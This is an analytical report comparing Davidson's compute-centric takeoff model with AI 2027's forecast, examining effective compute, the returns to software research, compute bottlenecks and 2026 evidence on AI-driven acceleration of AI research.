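The change in growth is smaller than the figures of 12 and 2.5 suggest, because 2.5 describes Davidson's model before wake-up. His average during takeoff is 0.5 OOMs a year, so the newer rate of 1.08 is about twice as fast (own calculation). The newer rate also may not last, because spending on training has grown about 2.5-fold a year and at that pace would reach hundreds of billions of dollars for each leading company by around 2030.

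In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander also reports that Davidson's 2023 model and Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. He relies on an earlier critic's comparison, not a separate measurement.

Algorithms may be improving even faster than Epoch AI estimated. Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considers a threefold yearly gain too low for catch-up progress, the rate at which the cost of matching existing AI capabilities falls. He found it plausible, in a comment on an analysis of test scores, that the cost of reaching a given score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, though he thought this overstated the progress in algorithms. Estimates based only on a model's main training run understate that progress because they omit later training and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

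If algorithms improved tenfold a year and physical compute grew fourfold, crossing the 4-OOM gap would take 2.5 years, or about one year with the same speedup from automation (own calculation). But catch-up progress may be a poor guide to takeoff. A small model that learns from a large one reproduces existing abilities with less compute, while takeoff requires abilities that no AI has yet.

Much of the difference between Davidson's headline figure of three years and AI 2027's figure of one year therefore comes from the numbers he used in 2023. With different numbers, his framework can produce a takeoff nearly as short as AI 2027's, although the two forecasts define the start and end of takeoff differently.

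### Converting human years into effective compute

AI 2027 expresses the remaining improvement in human-only years. Multiplying those years by a recent growth rate would overstate the progress they represent. At a threefold gain each year, 118 human-only years would improve algorithms by 56 orders of magnitude (own calculation), but a research team of fixed size would make much less progress than that because of diminishing returns.

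The formula for returns to software research allows for this. In the forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, cumulative research grows from 15 years at the superhuman AI researcher to 129 at superintelligence (15 + 19 + 95), a factor of 8.6, or 3.1 doublings. At their r of 4, each of these brings four doublings of software:

3.1 × 4 = 12.4 doublings, or about 3.7 OOMs

Starting from the superhuman coder, four human-only years earlier, the total is about 4.3 OOMs (own calculations).

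The match with Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude is mostly a coincidence. His gap ends when AI can do every cognitive task, while most of AI 2027's path comes after AI has taken over AI research. The units also differ, and doubling the value of an AI's research labour may not take the same progress as halving the compute needed for training. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they have not mainly been thinking in orders of magnitude.

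The result is also very sensitive to the last step, for which their 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million human-only years. With the earlier steps at their medians, the path from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence could be from 1.5 to 19 OOMs (own calculation). By default, Davidson's model allows software to improve by at most 12 OOMs. The calculation also holds r at 4, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to fall.

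The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is the best place to compare the distances, because both forecasts cover it. AI 2027 estimates that this step would take four years of human-only research, which the same formula converts to about 0.5 OOMs. If people kept making algorithms three times as efficient each year, they would gain 1.9 OOMs in those four years, although a team with no new staff or chips would probably gain less.

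In Davidson's model, AI that can automate half of all tasks still needs 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute to automate the rest. If the superhuman coder can automate 80% of research tasks and the remaining tasks are evenly spaced, it needs about 0.9 OOMs more (own calculations). AI 2027 therefore probably assumes a shorter remaining distance than Davidson's model, but the ranges overlap and the difference could be small.

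### What each measure can miss

Kokotajlo and Lifland object that researchers usually measure efficiency gains by how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old result. Measuring how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new result could give a far larger number. They compare the old algorithms to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. If old algorithms could never produce some new ability, no finite amount of effective compute describes the improvement.

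The reviewer gives a similar example, chain of thought, in which a language model reasons step by step before answering. This seemed to the reviewer to be a new kind of ability that efficiency measurements could not capture, and a few more advances like it might lead to AGI within years, whatever the simulation predicts. But the reviewer also thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson forecasts if progress does follow a model like his, because the gap is probably wider than 4 OOMs.

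Even when algorithms do only save compute, the saving may depend on scale. Davidson multiplies software by physical compute, so an algorithm that is ten times as efficient in a small training run is ten times as efficient in a large one. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites measurements by Droppo and Elibol that contradict this. They compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Above about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows faster than the transformer's own:

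LSTM compute ÷ (3.5 × 10^18) = (transformer compute ÷ (3.5 × 10^18))^1.18

By this formula, switching to transformers is equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute in a run of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,400 times as much in a run of 10^36 (own calculation). A forecaster who measured the benefit at the smaller scale would underestimate it at the larger one by a factor of about 150. With three such advances, the error would be a factor of several million. The formula is based on training runs far smaller than 10^36 FLOP and may not hold at that scale, but it still gives good reason to doubt that one number can describe an algorithm's efficiency.

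Human-only time avoids these problems because it measures the effort needed to reach a particular ability, whether that takes more efficient training or a new idea. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are wary of relying too much on mathematical models to predict new kinds of ability, and present their milestones as a complement to such models. But they returned to effective compute in the model they published in December 2025.

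No past data directly measures human-only time, because no research team has ever worked for years with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, starting from AI that could already do all its coding. The closest evidence is how long the field took to overcome earlier obstacles, but its staff and compute were growing throughout.

Effective compute is easier to check than years of human research, because researchers can count the FLOP in a training run and estimate how quickly algorithms improve. The reviewer suggested starting Davidson's simulation in 2012 and seeing how well it predicted the following decade. That would be only a partial test, because Davidson had chosen some of the inputs to fit those years. He also concedes that the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform is hard to measure, so even exact figures for effective compute would not show how much of the gap remains. To test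 AI 2027's human-only times as directly, a company would have to build a superhuman coder and then continue its research without using it.

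## Whether software progress can sustain itself

In both forecasts, AI speeds up AI research. They differ on how much each improvement helps with the next one once AI does the research and the stock of chips stays the same. The parameter r, the returns to software research, measures this. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their forecast implies an r of about 4. They give Davidson's best guess as 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in work he was about to publish in 2025. All three values are above 1, the usual threshold for AI-driven progress to accelerate without extra chips.

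Davidson's three-year takeoff ends at full automation and gets much of its speed from rising investment and better chips, so it doesn't need a software-only explosion. He considered what happens after full automation separately. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, he gave a 65% chance of a software-only singularity, which in the median case would raise effective compute by two to three orders of magnitude. AI 2027's takeoff forecast depends on a software-only explosion, because it assumes that training compute doesn't grow between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

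A software explosion of Davidson's median size, two to three orders of magnitude, might produce a superintelligent AI researcher but stop short of superintelligence. If each doubling in the value of AI's labour counts as a doubling of software, AI 2027's path from a superhuman AI researcher reaches the first milestone after about 1.4 orders of magnitude and the second after about 3.5 (own calculation, with every input at its median).

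### Davidson's 1.25, 2 and 1.2

The 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy uses another value, 1.25, which rests on Davidson's cautious assumption that software doubles every 2.5 years. If research spending had grown at the same rate but software had doubled faster, r would have been higher in proportion:

r = 1.25 × 2.5 ÷ (years for software to double)

Most measurements put the doubling time of software efficiency at one to two years, which gives an r between 1.6 and 3.1. An r of 2 corresponds to a doubling time of about 19 months (own calculations).

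The 1.25 also covers only efficiency improvements. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson multiplies r by 2 to allow for improvements in what AI can do with the same compute, which would turn 1.25 into 2.5. Either correction is enough to raise 1.25 to about 2. Davidson also fitted the 1.25 to past progress, while the 2 is for the moment when AI fully automates AI research. By then software would be closer to its limits, so r should be somewhat lower.

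His 2025 value of 1.2, down from 2, is a real move towards slower acceleration. It is not a return to 1.25, because his later definition of a doubling already includes better capabilities. With AI doing the research, each doubling would take 0.71 times as long as the last at r = 2 and 0.89 times as long at r = 1.2 (own calculation).

### Where AI 2027's value of 4 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive r from the same estimates as their 19 human-only years: ten years of research to an automated median researcher and five more to a superhuman one. Going from ten years to 15 is 0.58 doublings of cumulative research. In return, they expect research to go about five times as fast, based on their survey comparing the best researchers with the median. A fivefold gain is 2.32 doublings, so:

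r = log 5 ÷ log (15/10) = 2.32 ÷ 0.58 = 4.0

Small changes to these inputs change the result a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the case of ten more years, and the other rows after the first are this report's own calculations.

| Inputs | r |
|---|---|
| Ten years, then five more, for a fivefold gain | 4.0 |
| Ten more years instead of five | 2.3 |
| One more year, the low end of the 80% interval | 17 |
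| 25 more years, the high end of the 80% interval | 1.3 |
| A gain of 6.25, the survey's median answer | 4.5 |
| A gain of 3.25, the survey's median for research taste alone | 2.9 |
| 20 years of earlier research instead of ten | 7.2 |

AI 2027's uncertainty about the five years covers almost the whole dispute, and it acknowledges that this includes an r of 2. It also awkwardly uses a gain of about five to work out r, but 3.25 to work out how much faster a superintelligent AI researcher would make progress. Using 3.25 for both would lower r to 2.9.

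AI 2027's simulation calculates the next human-only time directly from the ten-year and five-year figures. It does not use r, which is a way to compare the result with Davidson's. The value of 4 follows from a judgment about how long people would need and eight friends' answers about how much researchers differ, so it is not independent evidence that software progress will accelerate.

### What a lower value does to the forecast

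Changing r while keeping AI 2027's other assumptions shows how much the one-year takeoff depends on it. Each fivefold gain in the value of AI's labour multiplies cumulative research by 5^(1/r). Starting from ten years, the total at the superhuman AI researcher is 10 × 5^(1/r). A superintelligent AI researcher is two more gains of the same size away, so people would need:

human-only years = 10 × 5^(1/r) × (5^(2/r) − 1)

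At r = 2, for example, cumulative research grows from ten years to 22 and then to 112, so the step takes people 89 years. Superintelligence is another 1.5 steps of that size away, or three fivefold gains:

human-only years = 10 × 5^(3/r) × (5^(3/r) − 1)

The table converts these to calendar time with the multipliers fixed at 25, 250 and 2,000. All its figures are this report's own calculations. The first two rows use the unrounded values of r, 3.97 and 2.32.

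| r | Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher: human-only years | Calendar years | Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence: human-only years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 0.3 | 80 | 0.1 |
| 2.3 | 60 | 0.9 | 560 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 89 | 1.4 | 1,100 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 520 | 8 | 31,000 | 52 |

The two steps together take a little over three years with Davidson's 2022 value and 60 years with his 2025 value, instead of about five months. The table leaves out the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027 bases on a separate estimate. A lower r would probably lengthen that step too. At r = 2, people would need 12 years instead of five to get from AI as good as the median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher, and the superhuman coder appears early in that stretch.

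When r is 1.2, progress in this version of the model doesn't accelerate. The step to a superintelligent AI researcher makes AI's labour 25 times as valuable but, by AI 2027's multipliers, speeds up research only tenfold. The next step of equal size therefore takes less time only if r is above about 1.4, instead of above 1 (own calculation).

But Davidson wouldn't forecast 60 years. In this calculation, a lower r slows the acceleration and also lengthens the first doubling after the superhuman AI researcher, because people must have done more research to get there and each doubling takes a larger addition to that research. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the first doubling would take about six weeks at r = 4 and 14 months at r = 1.2 (own calculation). Davidson instead bases the starting speed on how fast software has been improving, and he expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month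 or less, whatever the value of r.

If the first doubling takes a month and AI labour is the only input, the same values of r give very different results:

| r | Time for a 25-fold improvement | Time for 12 doublings, or 3.6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 months | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 2.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 6.9 months |
| 1 | 4.6 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 8.6 months | 8 years |

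AI 2027 puts a 25-fold improvement between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher. At r = 1.2, that improvement takes about four months, almost the same as AI 2027's median for the step (own calculations). The difference between r = 4 and r = 1.2 therefore matters much less than it first appears, provided that the forecasters agree on the starting speed and that a doubling of software is worth a doubling of labour. Whether r is above or below 1 matters more, particularly for larger improvements.

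### Measuring progress up and down

Kokotajlo and Lifland say most of their disagreement with Davidson about r comes from how he measures algorithmic progress. He mainly measures "down", by how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old result, rather than "up", by how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new one. They think the factor of 2 he uses to adjust for the difference is too small. Raising the 1.25 in Davidson's summary to 4 would take a factor of 3.2 (own calculation).

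Droppo and Elibol's comparison of transformers with the older LSTM design allows both measurements. According to their formula, a transformer needs about 6.8 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^24 FLOP (the gain measured down). An LSTM would need about 9.6 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP (the gain measured up). In doublings, the second gain is only 1.18 times the first, and this ratio is the same for any larger training run (own calculation), so a factor of 2 more than covers the difference in this example.

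Other evidence supports a factor close to Davidson's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main training run became 1.5 times as efficient each year in small runs and 2.5 times as efficient in frontier runs. Measuring how much less compute is needed to match an old result tends to give the slower rate, because old results usually come from smaller runs. At the frontier rate, efficiency doubles about 2.3 times as often (own calculation).

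Neither comparison can settle the question, because both use results that the old algorithms could reach with enough compute. The cases that best support Kokotajlo and Lifland's view are abilities that the old algorithms could never produce. For these abilities, the gain is infinite when measured by how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match the new ones.

An infinite gain in compute does not make r infinite, though, because the feedback loop depends on how much more research the new AI gets done. An ability that no amount of compute could have produced before may still speed up research by only 20%. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate avoids this problem by counting the value of research directly, but they have to assume that better algorithms will improve AI's research in the way that better researchers improve a company's.

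The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues also counts against an explosion on fixed chips. If algorithms have improved mostly at large scale, part of the benefit may have depended on training runs getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until there is more compute. Automated researchers could then find far better algorithms without being able to use them.

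The same paper offers a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected larger runs and had little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well with that amount of compute. Past data can't distinguish between these explanations because compute grew throughout the period it covers.

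### How fast and how far an explosion would go

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that an intelligence explosion is possible without additional chips. They relied on past estimates of how much research improves AI algorithms, which suggested that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. They also considered two other obstacles. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power.

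They think developers could work around both. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the delays could shrink as software improves. For example, if a training run takes four months, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets developers get the same result in 12 days (own calculation). To save time, developers would have to avoid using the whole gain to train a more capable system. In the AI 2027 scenario, after the superhuman coder arrives, developers mostly continue training their existing systems instead of retraining from scratch.

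Kokotajlo and Lifland also report a forecast from Davidson's then unpublished work. He gave a 50% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, three years of normal progress would happen in one year. He calculated that this was roughly three to four orders of magnitude of effective compute. In 2023 he had given a 65% chance of a software-only singularity, but a singularity could have produced less progress than this or taken longer, so the lower probability isn't evidence that he became more sceptical.

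A 50% chance is consistent with a best guess of 1.2 for r. If r stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took a month, 12 doublings would fit into seven months. But 1.2 is close enough to 1 that progress could slow down from the start if the estimate is modestly too high. r could also start above 1 and soon fall below it. In the 2025 model by Davidson and Houlden, where r falls as software nears its limit, the size of an explosion depends on how far away that limit is.

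Suppose each OOM of software improvement lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at software's limit. If r starts at r₀, progress accelerates until r falls to 1, which happens after software has gained a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the OOMs that remained at the start. The table shows how many OOMs software gains by that point (own calculation, with the constant decline chosen for simplicity).

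| r at the start | 4 OOMs below the limit | 12 OOMs below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |

The two limits come from a disagreement between forecasters. GATE, a later model that Epoch AI built on Davidson's, by default limits software efficiency to 10,000 times its 2025 level, or 4 OOMs. Davidson's default is 12 OOMs. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's limit far too low. They point out that AI may still be less efficient than people when it automates research, and that the human brain has known inefficiencies.

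Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for data and the compute that experiments need. Even if r started above 1, they expected it to drop below 1 after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Similarly, in the table's case with an r of 1.2 and a nearby limit, software improves about fivefold before progress begins to slow. In response, Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that data and experiments matter but expect r to stay well above 1.

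AI 2027 does allow for some decline in returns. To account for this in the last step to superintelligence, it raises the distance from 1.25 jumps to 1.5 and lowers the final multiplier, but these adjustments are small. If returns fell as quickly as in the left-hand column, even an r of 4 would bring only three OOMs before progress started to slow, less than the 3.5 that AI 2027's path needs.

### Evidence from 2026

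By 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for economists to ask whether the acceleration in AI progress was already self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition for this has three parts: the returns to research, how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

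They estimate that r, the returns to research, is about 1, because algorithms for the main training run became roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort also grew about threefold. At that rate, software efficiency doubles every seven or eight months, whereas Davidson assumed in 2023 that it doubled every two and a half years. Their r is still slightly lower than his because r depends on both growth rates, and companies were also adding researchers and chips much faster than he had assumed.

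They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling effective compute raises the score by about 4.5 points (own calculation from their figures). At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, so research effort has to double for progress to keep its pace. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% more research effort per point, and a larger increase would speed progress up.

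The best available data fall short of this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also note that research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity, because compute is a large part of what research needs.

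Their conclusion depends heavily on r, as repeating the calculation with other values shows. Each doubling of software requires research effort to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r). The table compares this factor with the increase that the reported productivity gains would provide (own calculations).

| r | Research effort needed per doubling of software | Enough with a fourfold gain in productivity (1.48 times)? | Enough with a twofold gain (1.22 times)? |
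|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | No | No |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | No | No |
| 2 | 1.41 times | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1.19 times | Yes | Yes |

The twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. With an r of 2 and the fourfold gain, the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. An r that high is consistent with the available data. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that all algorithmic improvements, including those after the main training run, made AI ten times as efficient each year. If research effort grew threefold each year, r would be about 2.1 (own calculation).

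Research effort may also have grown faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use of compute becomes a large part of research effort, r is lower than an estimate based only on the growth of staff and experiments.

The 2026 evidence therefore only weakly favours Davidson's recent value over AI 2027's. It measures r by efficiency, so AI 2027's value of 4, which counts the worth of AI's research, can't go directly into the last row. It also averages over a period in which AI mostly assisted human engineers. AI's effect could be very different after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

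METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and describes it as a first draft. The least certain part is how much faster algorithms improve as AI becomes more capable. The note lists several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and compute, but finds none of them overwhelming.

AI 2027's high multipliers depend on research taste, and some newer evidence bears on it. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of choices that AI and human researchers made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This suggests that AI's judgment is improving along with its coding, as AI 2027 predicts. But the 64% figure doesn't measure how much faster research would go, and it is far from the tenfold advantage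 that AI 2027 gives a superintelligent AI researcher.

AI's research skills were also uneven. Leading models generally beat people who had between eight and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, yet they often failed at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts that may not last. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no compute at all, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress could look self-sustaining for a while and then stop until AI learned to improve the other process.

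They also think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, than across all economically valuable abilities. Answers in those fields are easy to check, so AI can practise on its own. AI could then become superhuman at improving algorithms while its other abilities improved slowly for lack of data. This would support AI 2027's path as far as a superintelligent AI researcher, but the last step, to superintelligence, would still depend on skill at AI research carrying over to work where nobody can quickly check the answer.

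## How each model treats compute during takeoff

AI companies use compute to train AI and to run experiments. More compute for training makes the next system more capable even if its algorithms stay the same, while more compute for experiments helps researchers find better algorithms. In Davidson's model, both kinds of compute grow throughout takeoff, and AI makes them grow faster. AI 2027's calculation holds both fixed and still gives a shorter takeoff. Growth in compute therefore can't explain why AI 2027 is faster, and including it would widen the gap slightly. The more important disagreement is over how much a fixed supply of compute for experiments would limit an enormous number of AI researchers.

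### Training compute in Davidson's model

Before AI automates any research, Davidson expects the effective compute in the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and later by about 0.4. Most of this growth comes from chips. At first, his growth rates for spending, FLOP per dollar and the share of chips used in the largest run add up to about 0.5 OOMs a year, while software adds about 0.13. In the toy model that crosses four OOMs in eight years, physical compute accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth (own calculations).

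In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that developers could still raise the largest training run's share of the world's computing 1,000- to 10,000-fold. He expected that only a 10- to 100-fold increase would still be possible by 2030. Once the share stops rising, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's spending on compute. In his model, spending on the largest run then doubles about every three years until a single run costs around 1% of world GDP.

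Better chips depend on research, and the returns are high. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, compared with 1.25 doublings of software for software research. But the cumulative total responds slowly to a sudden rise in yearly spending. If yearly spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, the total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

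AI shortens this wait by quickly adding a lot of research. Its effect multiplies the effect of investment, so if investment doubles the inputs to chip research and automation doubles what they achieve, effective research quadruples. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more chips. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, growth in spending on the largest run also rises by four percentage points.

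The table shows Davidson's median doubling time for each quantity, in years. He calculated each median separately, so no row describes a single simulated future.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Two years before full automation, chips and software improve at the same rate. A year later, better chips add about 1 order of magnitude a year and better software about 1.5. The returns to chip research are so high that cumulative chip research has to grow by only about 46% a year to keep up that pace, while cumulative software research has to grow by about 280% (own calculations, ignoring researchers getting in each other's way).

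The figures for the final year are hard to believe. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 16 weeks, manufacturers have very little time to put each new design into production. The simulation includes a delay for this, but it also relies on economic growth to help pay for the chips, and Davidson himself considers that growth too fast.

His forecast depends on growth in compute because he assumes that software improves slowly. At that rate, software alone would take about 30 years to cross four orders of magnitude, or 12 with the 2.5-fold speedup from automation. If software efficiency tripled each year, as newer measurements suggest, it would take about eight years, or a little over three with automation (own calculations).

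### Why AI 2027 leaves growth out

Kokotajlo and Lifland say they didn't have time to model growth in training and experiment compute. Lifland called this the forecast's key simplification in a 2026 interview with AXRP. He and Kokotajlo also argue that more hardware would make it even more likely that AI progresses from a superhuman coder to superintelligence within a year.

Growth in the stock of chips adds little compute in one year but a lot over five. In *Compute Forecast*, another AI 2027 supplement, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. He expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the stock also rises. The table shows how many OOMs of compute each rate would add if it continued (own calculations).

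| Length of takeoff | World stock | Leading company | Share of a 4-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.35 | 0.53 | 9% to 13% |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 1.6 | 26% to 40% |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 2.7 | 44% to 66% |

In AI 2027, going from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about 4.3 orders of magnitude of software progress, if each doubling in the value of AI's work counts as a doubling of software. If training compute also grew 3.4-fold a year during that period, takeoff would be about two months shorter. About three quarters of that reduction would come before AI reaches the superhuman AI researcher stage, when software is improving most slowly (own calculation).

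Dean's growth rate for the leading company is close to what has happened since. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast implies that the power capacity of its data centres will grow about 2.5-fold a year, if "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12 by the end of 2027. With the 26% yearly gain in chips' energy efficiency that Dean assumes, compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year (own calculation).

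Such growth would not be assured in a longer takeoff. Dean expects the supply of silicon wafers to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power.

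### Where the scenario's new chips go

In the scenario itself, compute keeps growing after the superhuman coder arrives. Dean expects the leading company to use most of its new chips for experiments rather than larger training runs. The table gives his percentages for 2027 and the number of chips in H100 equivalents, calculated here from his figures.

| Use | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
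|---|---|---|
| All uses | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 30%, or 2.1 million | 20%, or 3 million |
| Research experiments | 14%, or 1 million | 35%, or 5.3 million |
| Running AI researchers | 6%, or 0.4 million | 6%, or 0.9 million |

Training compute grows by less than half in these nine months, while experiment compute grows more than fivefold. Dean says the company would keep training compute roughly constant partly for security, because it would not want to copy its model to more locations. He also keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6%, because a larger workforce would have too little compute for its experiments. He calls this part of his work a best guess, not an informed forecast.

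In AI 2027, the largest training run uses about 5% of the world's AI compute in the year before the superhuman coder arrives and less than 4% afterwards (own calculation). The scenario therefore lacks the rapid rise in this share that speeds up the start of takeoff in Davidson's model.

AI 2027 also gives AI a much smaller part in improving chips than Davidson's model does. Dean expects the average chip produced in 2027 to be about 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 with automated chip design, and 2.2 times without it. He thinks companies will use most of their automated researchers for other work, and that the usual gains in chip efficiency are getting harder to achieve. In Davidson's model, AI has several years to improve chips before it can automate everything.

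### Experiments as a limit on research

In Davidson's formula for software research, compute for experiments takes the place that machines and equipment have in the rest of the economy. Neither people nor AI can substitute for it completely, so extra labour eventually stops helping. A simplified version shows where the limit comes from:

research = [s × compute^ρ + (1 − s) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, s is the weight of experiments, and ρ is the strength of the bottleneck. If ρ is negative and labour is unlimited, the labour term disappears, and research can be at most (1/s)^(−1/ρ) times as fast as at the start. With ρ at −0.5, Davidson's best guess for bottlenecks between tasks, the limit is 100 times the starting speed if experiments have a weight of 10%, about 11 times at 30%, and 4 times at 50% (own calculations). For hardware research, he guesses that unlimited AI without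 more equipment could speed up progress about 100-fold.

In his full model, this limit keeps rising because the stock of chips grows, and doubling the compute for experiments doubles the limit. In AI 2027's calculation, compute stays fixed, yet the multiplier reaches 250 and then 2,000. Under this formula, extra labour alone could not produce multipliers that large unless experiments had a very small weight. Otherwise, AI would have to learn more from each experiment.

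Lifland recalled on AXRP that unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold in his team's newer model. Research taste, by contrast, multiplies the value of compute. If AI's taste made every experiment 20 times as informative, a 100-fold limit on the speedup would become 2,000-fold (own calculation). Lifland accepts that taste has a limit too, but expects that limit to matter later.

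### The polls on working with less compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate of the compute bottleneck on two polls they describe as nonscientific. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, about a quarter thought ten times as much compute would make their research less than 20% faster, and more than a third thought it would more than double their speed. A Slack poll of AI safety researchers gave a median speedup of 18%.

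The Slack poll also asked how fast research would go with a tenth as much compute. The median of the six answers was 60% of normal speed. Two of these answers came from one person, who expected theoretical research to continue at full speed and experimental research at half speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought research at leading AI companies would slow down more, so they lowered the figure to 40%.

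They then imagined that everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast on the same chips. For each hour of work, a researcher would have only a thirtieth as much compute. A thirtyfold cut equals about 1.48 tenfold cuts, so each hour of work would achieve this fraction of what it does now:

0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10) = 0.4^1.48 = 0.26

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the result as 22%, but their formula gives 26%. At 30 times the speed, the company would make progress nearly eight times as fast, not seven. Correcting this would raise one of their estimates for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier from 26 to about 29 (own calculation). The assumed 40% has a much larger effect, as the table shows (own calculations).

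| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with a thirtieth | Overall speedup from working 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the Slack median | 47% | 14 |
| 40%, AI 2027's assumption | 26% | 7.7 |
| 20%, the lowest Slack answer | 9% | 2.8 |
| 10%, if speed is proportional to compute | 3% | 1 |

With a guess of 20% for present-day researchers, the same method would give the superhuman AI researcher a multiplier of about 10 instead of 26. If the later multipliers fell in proportion, the three steps to superintelligence would take about 1.7 years instead of 0.9 (own calculation).

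The Slack respondents expected a tenfold cut in compute to hurt more than a tenfold increase would help, which suggests that compute matters more as it gets scarcer. Treating every cut alike may therefore be too optimistic for a thirtyfold cut. But with a third as much compute, researchers could at worst run the same experiments and wait three times as long for the results. So if a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the speed, a thirtieth must leave at least a third of that, or 13%, which gives an overall speedup of at least 4 (own calculation).

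AI also doesn't need to sleep, which the estimate leaves out. Lifland would have raised the speedup from 7 to about 10 to account for this. Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7, partly because round-the-clock work is less valuable than faster thinking and partly because he didn't want to extrapolate the polls much further.

The polls also give a rough estimate of how much research would speed up from the fivefold growth in experiment compute that the takeoff forecast omits. Based on the Slack answers about having more compute, this growth would make research about 1.1 times as fast by the end of 2027. Under AI 2027's 40% assumption, it would make research about twice as fast (own calculations). The higher figure seems more plausible for a company with vast amounts of AI labour and too few chips for its experiments.

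### Whether compute drives most progress

A more general objection to AI 2027 is that compute causes most AI progress. On this view, larger training runs matter far more than better algorithms, and finding better algorithms depends more on experiments than on who runs them. Many algorithmic advances may also have been ways to use larger training runs, so they might stop if the runs stopped growing. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that sceptics therefore expect a slow takeoff, in which AI would have to automate chip factories and wait for their output before it could improve much, which would take decades.

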